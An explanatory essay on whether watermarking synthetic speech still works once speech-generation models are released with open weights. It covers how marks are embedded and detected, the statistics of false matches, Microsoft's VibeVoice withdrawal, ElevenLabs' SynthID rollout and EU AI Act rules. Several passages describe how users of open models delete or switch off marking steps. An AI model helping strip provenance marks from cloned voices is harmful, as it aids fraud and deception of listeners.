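# Can Provenance Marking Survive the Open Release of Speech Generation Models?

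## How synthetic speech is produced, marked and checked

A speech generator is a computer model that produces speech from text or from another recording. Given a few seconds of someone's voice, many current models can imitate that person saying anything, which is called voice cloning. The same models are used for audiobooks and virtual assistants, but criminals also use them. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a fraud in which scammers imitated a chief executive's voice and told an employee to transfer $243,000. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, cite a fake recording that urged US voters to abstain.

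Provenance marking is an attempt to make synthetic speech recognisable. The developer of a generator hides an inaudible signal, called a watermark or mark, in the sound, and software called a watermark reader can find it later. A developer that runs the generator on its own servers can mark every clip before releasing it. But many developers publish open weights, meaning the model's trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and change. Whoever runs the model then decides whether to mark its output. People disagree about whether marking is still useful under those conditions, and part of the disagreement depends on how generators work.

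### From a sentence to a sound wave

Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that can produce the sentence "The meeting has moved to Thursday" in a colleague's voice, given a three-second recording of the colleague. Qwen Team, a group at the Chinese company Alibaba, released the model with open weights under a permissive licence.

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A speaker encoder condenses the voice sample into a list of numbers describing the voice. A language model, of the same family as those behind chatbots, then predicts the speech piece by piece. Alternatively, the user can supply the recording with its transcript, and the model continues in the same manner, which preserves rhythm and intonation better. In the version of Qwen3-TTS built for speed, each piece covers 80 milliseconds and consists of 16 codes.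 Each code identifies one of 2,048 entries in a learned table. The first code mostly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 add acoustic detail.

For a two-second sentence, the language model outputs 25 pieces, or 400 codes. A sound file at 24,000 samples per second needs 48,000 numbers for the same two seconds. The last part of the generator, the waveform decoder, produces these numbers. Here the decoder is half of a neural codec, a learned compressor that reduces audio to tokens and regenerates the sound from them.

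Other generators follow the same outline with different internal features. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeVoice, a Microsoft model whose features are continuous numbers instead of table entries. It uses only 7.5 frames per second. For each frame, a small network refines random noise in ten steps, and the decoder expands the result into 3,200 audio samples. *FlexiVoice* (2026) adds a stage that converts its codes into a mel-spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment, which a vocoder then turns into a waveform. Vocoders and codec decoders are the two main kinds of waveform decoder, but some models use neither. *BareWave* (2026) goes from text to waveform in a single model with no separate vocoder, so a marking method that needs a distinct last component can't be used on it.

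### Where a mark can enter

Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, distinguish three places: the finished audio, the features and the weights.

To add a post-hoc watermark, a separate program takes finished audio and returns a marked copy. It works on the output of any generator, and equally on music or a genuine recording. A company can also run it as the last step of its own speech service, which makes it a form of generator-side marking (marking by the system that produces the speech). If the company publishes the code, a user can save the unmarked audio just before the program calls the marking step.

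Alternatively, the mark can be added to the model's internal features before the waveform decoder turns them into sound. One system that Ren and colleagues review adds the message to the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and another attaches it to the codec tokens. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that injects the message at several stages of generation. It accepts a different message for each request, so a service can give every customer a distinct one without retraining. This flexibility becomes a weakness once the code is public because the message is a separate input, and as Ren and colleagues point out, a user can alter or remove it by editing a few lines of code.

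The remaining option is to change the weights before release so that the generator produces speech that is already marked. Ren and colleagues propose this kind of watermark for open models because it leaves no marking step to delete, although someone who holds the weights can still retrain or replace them. The three places overlap a little in practice. *VocBulwark* (2026), for example, adds marking parameters to a vocoder and leaves its original parameters unchanged.

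### How AudioSeal hides and finds a mark

Engineers used to design watermarks by hand, choosing which frequencies or moments to alter. In most recent systems, neural networks learn the signal instead. These systems usually place a stage of simulated damage between an embedder and a reader. AudioSeal, the post-hoc watermark that San Roman and colleagues developed at Meta, is a widely used example.

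AudioSeal's embedder takes a one-second clip of speech, which is 16,000 samples at the rate it uses, and outputs a waveform of the same length. The program adds this waveform, the mark, to the speech. The detector takes a clip and outputs the probability that the mark is present at each sample.

During training, the damage stage first picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each. In each stretch it restores the unmarked speech (probability 0.4), substitutes silence (0.2) or a piece of another clip (0.2), or changes nothing (0.2). This trains the reader to detect where the mark starts and stops, which later lets it find a few synthetic words inside a longer genuine recording. Next the stage applies an ordinary edit such as a filter, noise, an echo, a change of speed or MP3 compression. Edits that the reader handles badly come up more often.

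Both networks then adjust to reduce the reader's mistakes. They are trained jointly so that corrections for these mistakes also pass back through the damage to the embedder, which gradually shifts towards signals that survive it intact. Some kinds of damage, including MP3 compression, mathematically block this backward flow. San Roman and colleagues avoid this by computing the corrections as if the compression had left the signal unchanged.

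With only that objective, the embedder would learn to make the mark loud, so training adds several penalties that favor a quieter one. The most distinctive relies on auditory masking, the ear's failure to notice a faint sound when a stronger one occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range. The training program divides the speech and the mark into small cells of time and frequency and compares their loudness in each cell. The penalty is greatest in the cells where the mark is loudest relative to the speech. As a result, the mark follows the speech closely and sits mostly in the lower frequencies, where speech has most of its energy.

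To check a clip, AudioSeal's reader averages its probabilities over the whole recording and reports a mark if the average exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. The embedder can also blend a 16-bit message into the mark, and the reader has 16 extra outputs to recover it, one for each bit.

### Payload, bit accuracy and the cost of a stronger mark

The message is the mark's payload, and its length limits how many sources the mark can distinguish. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested attribution among as many as 10,000 users, which takes at least 14 bits, since 13 bits give only 8,192 combinations. AudioSeal's 16 bits give 65,536, but if messages are drawn at random and nobody checks for duplicates, two sources can get the same one long before all the combinations are used. When Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*,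 drew random AudioSeal messages for 200 recordings, two recordings got the same one. Some watermarks have no payload, and their readers report only whether a mark is present.

Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the reader gets right. A reader that guesses will get about half the bits right, so the floor is about 50%. A bit accuracy of 75% on a 16-bit message is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, because random bits match at least 12 of the 16 about 4% of the time.

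Developers can usually raise bit accuracy by making the mark stronger, but this lowers sound quality somewhat. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a version of AudioSeal meant for live audio by putting marked clips through ten kinds of routine processing and counting how often all 16 bits came out right. Doubling the strength of the mark raised that share from 84% to 89%, but lowered the clips' score on PESQ, a standard automatic measure of speech quality, from 4.55 to 4.39. A longer payload leaves less signal for each bit, and San Roman and colleagues expect robustness (the mark's ability to survive changes to the audio) to be greatest when the payload is as small as possible.

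### How often chance produces a match

A watermark reader outputs bits even when a clip is unmarked. Anyone who relies on the payload as evidence needs to know how often those bits will match a real message by chance.

If each bit from an unmarked clip is a fair coin toss, independent of the others, the probability of a false match can be found by counting strings. Only one of the 2^16 = 65,536 possible 16-bit strings matches the expected message in full, so the probability is 1 in 65,536, or about 1.5 in 100,000. With 32 bits, the rule can allow a few errors and still produce fewer false matches. Suppose it accepts any string with at least 30 correct bits. One string has no errors, 32 have one, and 496 have two (the number of ways to choose 2 positions out of 32). That makes 529 acceptable strings out of roughly 4.29 billion, or about 1.2 in 10 million. In general, the probability of at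 least k matches among n bits is the number of strings with n − k errors or fewer, divided by 2^n.

| Rule | Acceptable strings | Chance of a false match | Expected false matches in a billion unmarked clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 bits | 1 | 1.5 in 100,000 | about 15,000 |
| at least 15 of 16 | 17 | 2.6 in 10,000 | about 260,000 |
| at least 30 of 32 | 529 | 1.2 in 10 million | about 120 |

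The longer payload produces far fewer false matches, even though it tolerates two errors. A 16-bit payload is too short to tolerate errors, since allowing just one multiplies the false matches by 17.

All of this assumes that the checker is looking for one particular message. If a platform accepts any of 1,000 registered 16-bit messages, each unmarked clip has a 1,000 in 65,536 chance, about 1.5%, of matching one of them by accident. This is one reason it helps that AudioSeal decides whether a mark is present separately from reading the message.

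The coin-toss assumption can also fail. San Roman and colleagues ran the reader of WavMark, another learned watermark, on 10,000 genuine speech samples. The raw scores centred on about 0.38 instead of 0.5, the dividing line between a 0 and a 1. The reader was therefore strongly biased towards 0, and a message made mostly of zeros would match genuine speech far more often than the formula predicts. If, for example, each bit came out 0 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, a message of 16 zeros would match by chance about 28 times in 100,000, some 18 times the rate for a fair coin.

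The calculation therefore needs to be paired with a measured false positive rate, the share of genuine or unmarked clips that a checker wrongly flags. Kazempourradi and colleagues converted 46 unmarked clips to three sample rates each and ran the readers on the originals and two processed versions, for 414 readings in all. AudioSeal's reader never reported a mark. The reader for Perth, an open watermark without a payload, reported one 18 times, always on the same 2 clips. AudioSeal's result is encouraging but limited evidence, because zero false alarms on 46 clips is statistically compatible with a false positive rate as high as 7.7%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,688 separate clips without a false alarm.

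Even small false positive rates matter because platforms handle so much audio. San Roman and colleagues imagine a platform that processes a billion clips a day. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, its staff would have to review a million clips by hand every day.

### Other ways to check a recording

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin, attached to the file and stating, for example, who made it and with what software. Anyone can verify the signature, but forging one without the signer's secret key is very hard. The record is easily lost, however. The signature covers the file's exact contents, and Kazempourradi and colleagues note that re-encoding the file or uploading it to a platform can strip or invalidate the record. C2PA, the main standard for such records, allows a watermark to point back to a missing record.

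Deepfake detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the clip. They are classifiers trained on examples of genuine and synthetic speech, and they score each new clip from its sound alone. The user picks a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. A lower EER is better, but the figure is easy to misread when fakes are rare. If 1% of a million clips are fake, a detector with an EER of 5% catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes at that threshold but also flags 49,500 genuine clips, so only about one in six flagged clips is synthetic. Speech from an unseen generator, one whose output was absent from the training examples, may also not resemble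 anything the detector has learned to recognise.

Another approach is to authenticate genuine recordings and leave synthetic speech unmarked. A recording device or news organisation signs or watermarks its own audio at the moment of capture. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025) distinguishes robust watermarks, which should survive processing, from fragile ones, which editing destroys. Fragile watermarks can be useful here because their loss reveals tampering. When a recording passes the check, someone has vouched for it. A recording without a signature may still be genuine, as nearly all recordings made so far are.

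### Present and absent marks

Finding a mark in a clip is evidence that the clip is synthetic. The lower the false positive rate, the stronger the evidence, provided nobody has put the mark on a genuine recording (a post-hoc program will mark any audio it receives). A missing mark doesn't show whether a clip is genuine or synthetic. The clip may be genuine, it may come from a generator that never had a marking step or whose user deleted that step, or its mark may not have survived.

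A mark is much stronger evidence that a clip is synthetic than a missing mark is that it is genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector finds marks on 30% of all synthetic clips in circulation and wrongly reports one on 1 genuine clip in 10,000. It is then 3,000 times as likely to report a mark on a synthetic clip as on a genuine one, which would settle most arguments about whether a marked clip is synthetic. But the detector finds no mark on 70% of synthetic clips and nearly all genuine ones. Someone who thought a clip had a 50% chance of being fake should therefore lower that only to about 41% after learning that the detector found no mark.

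The result depends almost entirely on the 30%. If readers found marks on 95% of synthetic clips, a missing mark would lower the probability of a fake to about 5%, and people could place a good deal of trust in an unmarked clip. Open weights affect this share. For a bank or a newsroom, the relevant share is the one among clips made to deceive, and the people who make those have the most reason to switch the marking off.

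## The case that open release makes marking futile

Sceptics about marking open models start from what people can do once a speech generator is on their own computers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whoever runs an open model controls its code, so a separate marking step is optional.
2. A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.
3. Generators that produce unmarked speech of similar quality are already in circulation.
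4. People who mean to deceive are the likeliest to choose an unmarked route.

If all four are true, marks will mostly appear on audiobooks, game characters and hobby podcasts, while cloned voices in fraudulent phone calls will have none. The argument would apply even to a watermark that nobody could remove, because it concerns clips that never receive one.

A deceiver needs only one way to generate unmarked speech, either by leaving out a marked model's marking step or by using a model that never had one. Putting the mark in the weights, as Ren and colleagues propose, would close off the first option for that developer's model, but users could still download somebody else's. Because nobody can recall released weights, both options will remain available permanently. They do harm only if the wrong people use them, so the argument also depends on the claim about what deceivers choose, which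 has the least evidence behind it.

### Control of the code

Ren and colleagues accept the first premise, but take it as a reason to mark the weights rather than give up on marking.

CSM, a speech model that Sesame released in March 2025, shows how loosely a mark can be attached. A voice-cloning tool built on the model, isaiahbjork's *csm voice cloning*, contains a copy of Sesame's code. The program finishes the waveform before passing it to SilentCipher, a post-hoc watermark from Sony. A comment above this step asks users to "be a responsible AI citizen and keep the watermarking in place". Sesame could do little more than ask, because it had given the code away. The code also contains the payload, a list of five numbers, next to a warning that it is public and not secure. Sesame advises anyone who builds another application on CSM to choose their own payload and keep it secret.

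Resemble AI's open model Chatterbox adds the Perth watermark to every clip by default. To get unmarked speech for a test corpus, Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, switched off the built-in marking in six open systems: Chatterbox, Chatterbox-Turbo, DramaBox, Kyutai, Orpheus and Sesame CSM.

The premise holds for marks added in a separate step, but it applies only to whoever runs the model, who isn't always the person who wants the speech. In September 2025 a commenter on the forum Hacker News ran the smaller VibeVoice model on an old processor and waited 832 seconds for a 66-second clip. Someone without a suitable graphics card may prefer a copy that a company or a hobbyist hosts, and then the host decides whether to mark the speech.

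### VibeVoice: a release and its withdrawal

In 2025 Microsoft tried to withdraw a speech model it had already released openly. The model, VibeVoice, came out on 25 August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the software. It could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and it could clone a voice from a recording. A larger version, known as VibeVoice-Large or VibeVoice-7B, followed a day later.

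Microsoft listed several safeguards in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, a copy of which is preserved in Jinstudio's *VibeVoice*. Microsoft wrote that it had added a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", to every synthesised file, along with an inaudible watermark so that third parties could verify where the audio came from. It also logged hashed requests to the model to look for patterns of abuse. The card prohibited cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, including for ransom or satire.

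Microsoft removed VibeVoice's text-to-speech code less than two weeks after releasing it. In a notice still on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), dated 5 September, the company wrote that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The repository had probably disappeared a day earlier. vibevoice-community (2025), a volunteer-run copy of the project, dates its backup to 4 September and describes it as a response to the removal. It also reports that Microsoft's repository came back on 5 September without the code.

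In an earlier version of its notice, which a Hacker News commenter copied at the time, Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft later removed that condition, which no developer could meet for copies already on other people's machines. In *VibeVoice-TTS*, the project's document for the speech model, the line "Disabled due to widespread misuse" has replaced the installation instructions.

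Neither notice describes the misuse or gives the number of cases. Microsoft had declared satire and advertising with cloned voices out of scope along with fraud, so "misuse" could cover quite different things.

By then the model had spread too far to withdraw. On 4 September a user called aoi-ot had uploaded the larger model's weights to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror of the whole model family, takes its 17.6-gigabyte copy of the larger model from that upload and the missing code from the volunteers' backup. AEmotion Studio maintains that the MIT licence still applies to the weights Microsoft released. Sarracino relied on the same licence when he copied Microsoft's code into *VibeVoice ComfyUI* (2025), a plug-in for a popular image and audio program. The volunteers also added code for fine-tuning, which lets users adapt the model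 to a new voice or language.

In August 2026, almost a year after the notice, Microsoft itself still offered the smaller model's weights, a 5.41-gigabyte download, on its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page. Anyone could combine them with the volunteers' code.

Developers can't recall released weights, because a downloaded file has no link back to its developer. VibeVoice shows how little time a developer has, since other people had copies of the larger model within ten days of its release.

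Microsoft's next speech generator, VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025, speaks only in preset voices. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft doesn't publish the component that users would need to create new ones. Getting around this is harder than deleting a marking step from code they hold, because users would have to train a replacement for the missing component.

### Were VibeVoice's marks in the code or in the weights?

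AEmotion Studio describes VibeVoice's safeguards as "baked into the released weights". If the marks are in the weights, everyone who copied the model also copied the marks, and the case counts against the futility argument.

That can't be true of all three safeguards. A weights file is a collection of numbers and can't log requests. Logging requires a program that receives requests and records them, most likely on a server that Microsoft ran. AEmotion Studio offers no test or explanation for the other two.

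Microsoft's account of the training doesn't support the idea either. According to the model card, Microsoft trained the components that convert sound to features and back, froze them, and then trained the language model and the small network that refines each frame. The card mentions no stage in which any component learned to produce a mark, though a short summary could have left one out.

The surviving code also suggests that the marks were not in the weights, but it does not establish where they were. A re-uploaded demonstration script, technicalheist's *inference_from_file.py*, loads the model, generates speech and saves it with no visible step that adds a disclaimer or a watermark, although the functions it calls could contain one. Sarracino's list of the packages that his plug-in needs includes no watermarking library, whereas the corresponding list for CSM includes SilentCipher. By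 August 2026 the larger model was also available in a version for Transformers, a widely used software library. The VibeVoice page for that version repeats Microsoft's statements about marking, but its sample code has no marking step either.

Several people who ran the model discussed the results on Hacker News in September 2025, including sound artefacts and accents in Finnish. None of them mentioned a spoken disclaimer, which would have been hard to miss. Forum comments are weak evidence, but these fit the possibility that Microsoft marked only the output of a demonstration it hosted itself.

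The marks were therefore probably not in the weights. They may have been somewhere in the released code, or the open release may never have marked anything. Anyone with an untouched copy could check for the disclaimer by generating a clip and listening to it. Checking for the inaudible watermark requires Microsoft's watermark reader, for which the model card refers people to a contact address. Until someone runs these checks, VibeVoice offers little evidence about whether users remove marks, though it is good evidence that a developer can't recall a model.

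### Which open models ship with a mark

Müller and Debus's six systems, together with VibeVoice, make a partial survey of marking in open speech models:

| Open release | Mark by default | Where the mark enters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox, Chatterbox-Turbo, DramaBox | Perth | Separable from the model |
| Sesame CSM | SilentCipher | Separate step after the waveform decoder |
| Kyutai, Orpheus | Müller and Debus refer to built-in marking but don't name it | Separable from the model |
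| VibeVoice | Spoken disclaimer and an unnamed watermark, according to Microsoft | Unclear, probably not in the weights |

Several developers evidently ship open models with a mark, but no release in the table is known to have one in its weights. The table can't show what share of the leading open models of 2026 are marked, because Müller and Debus picked the systems for a watermarking experiment that didn't need a representative sample. They didn't include Qwen3-TTS, or Kokoro, Fish and Higgs Audio, three generators that Hacker News users recommended alongside VibeVoice. A proper survey would generate speech with each of the most downloaded models as released and record which ones add a mark.

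The futility argument doesn't depend on that share being large, because anyone who wants an unmarked generator needs only one good one. That generator may even have been marked when it was released. Müller and Debus obtained unmarked speech from all six of their systems, so for open models the premise about unmarked generators largely follows from the premise about control of the code. The only exception would be a model with the mark in its weights, because control of the code alone wouldn't remove it.

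"Similar quality" is harder to establish. In Microsoft's own tests of VibeVoice, reported by The Decoder, speech-recognition software had a transcription error rate of 1.29% on VibeVoice's output, against 1.73% for Google's Gemini and 2.39% for the commercial service ElevenLabs. The test used eight long transcripts, about an hour of audio, and measured how clear the speech was, not how closely it resembled a particular person. On Hacker News, one user held that no model running on a home computer was as good as ElevenLabs, while another doubted that ElevenLabs could keep its commercial lead now that open models were this good. A telephone line removes much of the fine detail in a voice, so any remaining difference may not matter for phone fraud.

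The premise may also hold only for a time. A copy of VibeVoice-Large will sound the same in 2030 as it did in 2025, but listeners may expect better by then. If the best new generators all had marks that users couldn't remove, people who wanted unmarked speech would have to use older models, and the gap in quality would grow each year. This has not happened so far, and a single strong unmarked release would close the gap.

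### Which route a deceiver would take

Sceptics usually treat the remaining premise, about people who mean harm, as obvious. People who mean harm do have an incentive to avoid marking, because a mark can only hurt someone who is passing off synthetic speech as genuine, and avoiding it takes little effort.

The direct test of what such people actually do would be to collect clips from known frauds and hoaxes, work out which generator produced each one, and check for the mark that the generator adds by default. Microsoft found enough misuse of VibeVoice to call the misuse widespread, so it may have been able to run a test like this on its own model. Microsoft didn't state in its notices whether the misused clips had the disclaimer or the watermark.

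Deceivers may not always bother to remove a watermark. The victim of a fraudulent phone call doesn't run a watermark reader, and if nobody else checks the call either, the fraudster gains nothing by removing the mark. The incentive appears only once phone companies, banks or platforms start checking. The premise that deceivers will remove marks therefore becomes more plausible the more people rely on marks. This helps the sceptics' case, since marking would begin to fail just as it became useful. It also means that evidence from a period with little checking, even if someone gathered it, would be a poor guide to behaviour after checking became routine.

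Some deceivers are careless or unskilled and will use whatever is easiest to install, though no one knows how many. The premise is therefore reasonable for determined offenders but less safe for everyone else.

### Omitting a mark and being able to omit it

Defenders of marking reply that a user who can omit a mark may still leave it in place. Most people who install a speech generator want a voice for a video or an audiobook. They can't hear the mark, and removing it would take effort for no benefit. If so, marking by default would cover a large share of open models' output, even though any user could switch it off. The value of that coverage would depend on which clips it includes.

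The reply is plausible, but it also rests on an assumption about behaviour, and there seem to be no published figures on how many users keep the default. Müller and Debus infer from Chatterbox's default that a large share of synthetic speech now circulates with a mark, but they cite no count. Developers can't easily supply one, because a model on someone else's computer need not send any data back. A researcher could collect public clips whose makers credit Chatterbox and run the Perth reader on them, although those makers are probably among the more cooperative users.

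The evidence that people leave marking on consists of a handful of examples. The CSM voice-cloning tool keeps both the marking step and the comment that asks users to leave it in place. tzmartin's *csm-1b*, a duplicate of Sesame's online demonstration, seems to keep both too, since it still includes the watermarking file. Both developers had the code and could have deleted the step. Müller and Debus also learned that a company selling a deepfake detector had trained it on large amounts of Chatterbox speech, and the detector's reaction to Perth suggests that whoever generated the speech had left marking on.

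Some users who intend no deception still dislike marks. In *Watermark*, a discussion on Chatterbox's Hugging Face page, a user called eugenc33 compared the default mark to a free sandwich with the giver's initials carved into the bread, and argued that a company should trust its open licence or not release the model. A member of Resemble AI answered that people who didn't like the mark needn't use the software. Other users choose a model for reasons unrelated to marking. In a Hacker News thread from spring 2026, a user who had tried the larger VibeVoice model found that it used a lot of memory and was rather slow, and still preferred Chatterbox Turbo, which marks its output by default.

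The original developer also doesn't always set the default. Many people install a plug-in, a mirror or a version rewritten for another library instead of Microsoft's or Sesame's own code. Whoever writes that version decides whether to keep the marking step, and may drop it just because it needs an extra package or slows the program down. Everyone who installs the rewritten version then produces unmarked speech, including people who would never have removed a mark themselves.

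## The case for marking anyway, and the law that requires it

Defenders of marking can agree with sceptics that determined deceivers will find an unmarked generator. They argue that such people cause only part of the trouble, and that marking all other generated speech takes very little effort.

Deceptive recordings can start as clips whose makers meant no harm. Whoever runs a model controls its marking step, but someone else may use the output to deceive. Suppose a comedian clones a politician's voice for a sketch and posts it with a caption that makes the joke clear. Someone else cuts out twenty seconds and reposts them, without the caption, as a leaked recording. The comedian had no reason to turn the mark off, and the reposter never ran the generator, so could not disable its marking step. The reposter has only a finished clip with a signal running all the way through it, which is much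 harder to cut away than a caption or spoken disclaimer.

The futility argument also mostly doesn't apply to hosted services. Their users receive finished audio and never handle the code, so they can't skip the marking step, and the release of open models elsewhere doesn't change that. Some harmful clips come from these services. In January 2024, ElevenLabs banned an account over a fake recording of President Biden's voice that urged US voters to abstain.

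A mark could give platforms an inexpensive first check. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 100,000 are synthetic, and half of the synthetic clips have a readable mark. A watermark reader with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would correctly label 50,000 synthetic clips and mislabel 90 genuine ones, so the platform could apply the labels automatically. A deepfake detector with an equal error rate of 5% would catch 95,000 synthetic clips but also flag 45,000 genuine ones, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong.

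Marks give the platform reliable labels for part of its traffic, but they don't make the unmarked clips any easier to classify. After the marked clips are removed, the detector still flags the same 45,000 genuine recordings, now alongside only 47,500 fakes.

### SynthID at ElevenLabs

In June 2026, ElevenLabs began adding a mark of this kind, Google DeepMind's inaudible watermark SynthID, to the audio it generates, starting with text-to-speech for free users. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher gives growing legal pressure as one reason, along with public accountability if someone gets past the company's other safeguards. The announcement describes the detection rate as high and the false positive rate as low but gives no figures.

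ElevenLabs expanded its watermarking in stages. Its page *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* listed free text-to-speech and some paid features as covered, with music, dubbing and all subscription tiers planned for July. By August, the page no longer named SynthID but otherwise described the same coverage. Nothing ElevenLabs generated before June 2026 has the mark, so its absence from an older clip is no evidence about whether the company made it.

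Anyone with an account can upload a clip to ElevenLabs' free reader, the Audio Detector, which is designed to look for a mark first and fall back on an older classifier if it finds none. It recognises only ElevenLabs' own marks, and the company warns that it won't find SynthID marks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. Google has its own SynthID check, which is available in Gemini, Chrome and Google Search, according to the European Broadcasting Union. Someone with a suspicious clip therefore has to guess which company's generator produced it, or try one reader after another.

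In the summer of 2026, platforms did not yet have the easy first check. ElevenLabs assured customers in *Will watermarks cause my content to be flagged, downranked, or demonetized* that no other platform could detect its marks. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* list a test version of an interface that could change this. It lets other software submit a clip to check whether the clip has an ElevenLabs mark and, where possible, which model made it and when.

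A platform that wanted to cover the whole market would need many such connections, and their errors would add up. With 20 independent readers, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1 genuine clip in 500 would set off at least one of them.

### How many harmful clips a mark could reach

The value of marking depends on how many harmful clips still have a readable mark when someone checks them. A rough formula is:

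coverage = survival × (hosted share + open share × share shipped with marks × share of users who keep them)

Survival is the share of marks that a reader can still find after a clip has been compressed, edited and uploaded. The hosted share is the proportion of harmful clips that come from hosted services with marking. In this simple version, all the others come from open models. The last two inputs refer only to the open models and users behind harmful clips.

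Suppose, purely for illustration, that survival is 0.9, the hosted share is 0.4, half of the open models ship with marks, and half of their users keep them:

0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495

Readers could then flag about half of harmful clips. If someone initially thought a clip had a 50% chance of being fake, finding no mark would lower that to about 34%. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at these values.

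| Input | Starting value | Coverage if the input is 0.1 | Coverage if the input is 0.9 | Gain from a rise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.9 | 5.5% | 49.5% | 5.5 points |
| Hosted share (open models supply the rest) | 0.4 | 29% | 83% | 6.75 points |
| Open models shipped with marks | 0.5 | 39% | 60% | 2.7 points |
| Users who keep the marks | 0.5 | 39% | 60% | 2.7 points |

The origin of the clips matters most, followed by survival, but origin matters only because three-quarters of the clips from open models end up unmarked in this example. If every open model had a mark that no user could leave out, coverage would be 90% wherever the clips came from. The two inputs for open models appear to have little effect in the table because each limits the other, but raising both to 0.9 would bring coverage to 80%.

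The inputs also tend to be correlated. If deceivers avoid marks, as the sceptics expect, they will leave hosted services and switch off marking in open models. With a hosted share of 0.1 and 10% of open-model users keeping the mark, coverage falls to 13%. If most harmful clips instead come from careless people on hosted services, with a hosted share of 0.7 and 80% of open-model users keeping the mark, coverage rises to 74%. Marking can itself change the hosted share. If half of the deceivers on hosted services responded by moving to unmarked open models, coverage would drop from about 50% to about 32%.

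A count of the generators used in real voice fraud would narrow this range, but no one seems to have published one. The Biden recording is a single case, and known cases probably overstate the role of hosted services, because a hosting company has account records that can connect a clip to its maker. If a victim doesn't record a fraudulent call made with an open model, nobody may ever identify the model.

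The formula also holds only if somebody runs the right reader on every clip. If platforms did so for only half of the harmful clips they received, the 50% would fall to 25%. In August 2026, no other company's platform was checking clips for ElevenLabs' marks.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, including speech generators, to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. A provider is roughly whoever develops a system and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small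 and medium-sized companies.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need a mark. Synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate their own words are an exception.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that this amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The law gave providers of generators already on the market extra time to comply, until 2 December 2026. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August.

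The Act requires the provider to mark output even where the user has no duty to disclose it. A separate rule requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but only when the use is professional. Someone who clones a voice for fun and posts the result on social media is exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a deepfake on a personal Christmas card, which the sender needn't label but the provider must still mark. For private clips, the provider's mark is the only indication of origin that the Act requires.

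Platforms that only distribute other people's clips have no duty under the Act to look for marks. The Commission strongly encourages these platforms to preserve marks and help people find them.

### How the Code of Practice treats open models

Article 50(2) leaves the choice of technique open. Providers who want more detail can follow the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026 by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, six independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission stresses in its overview, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Code does make compliance easier to show, and providers who don't sign have to demonstrate it in some other way. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated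 Content* (2026), the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the board of member states' representatives agreed the next day.

For audio, signatories commit to at least two layers of marking: signed metadata recording that the content is AI-generated, and an inaudible watermark that remains if the metadata is lost. They must also offer a free tool for reading the marks, although smaller providers may charge heavy users. The marks should survive ordinary processing, including playback through a loudspeaker and re-recording, and signatories must test them against deliberate attacks. The Code sets no performance threshold for any of this. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that providers will rely on their own tests until common benchmarks exist.

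The drafters originally planned to go much further on open models. In their December 2025 draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza*, Bontcheva, Pedreschi and colleagues (2025) wanted signatories who released open-weight models to use marks "encoded in the weights during model training". The law firm Cooley remarked in its *EU AI Act* that this came despite the Act's exemptions for such models.

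By March 2026 the measure was gone. Agence Europe reported on the new draft under the headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made any measures that went beyond the Act's obligations voluntary.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
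|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the weights of open models | Signatories will use them | No such measure | No such measure |
| Marking by providers of models | Signatories will do it | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Removal of marks by users | Terms or documentation must prohibit it | Same, but for open licences an alert to users is enough | As in March, but for metadata only |
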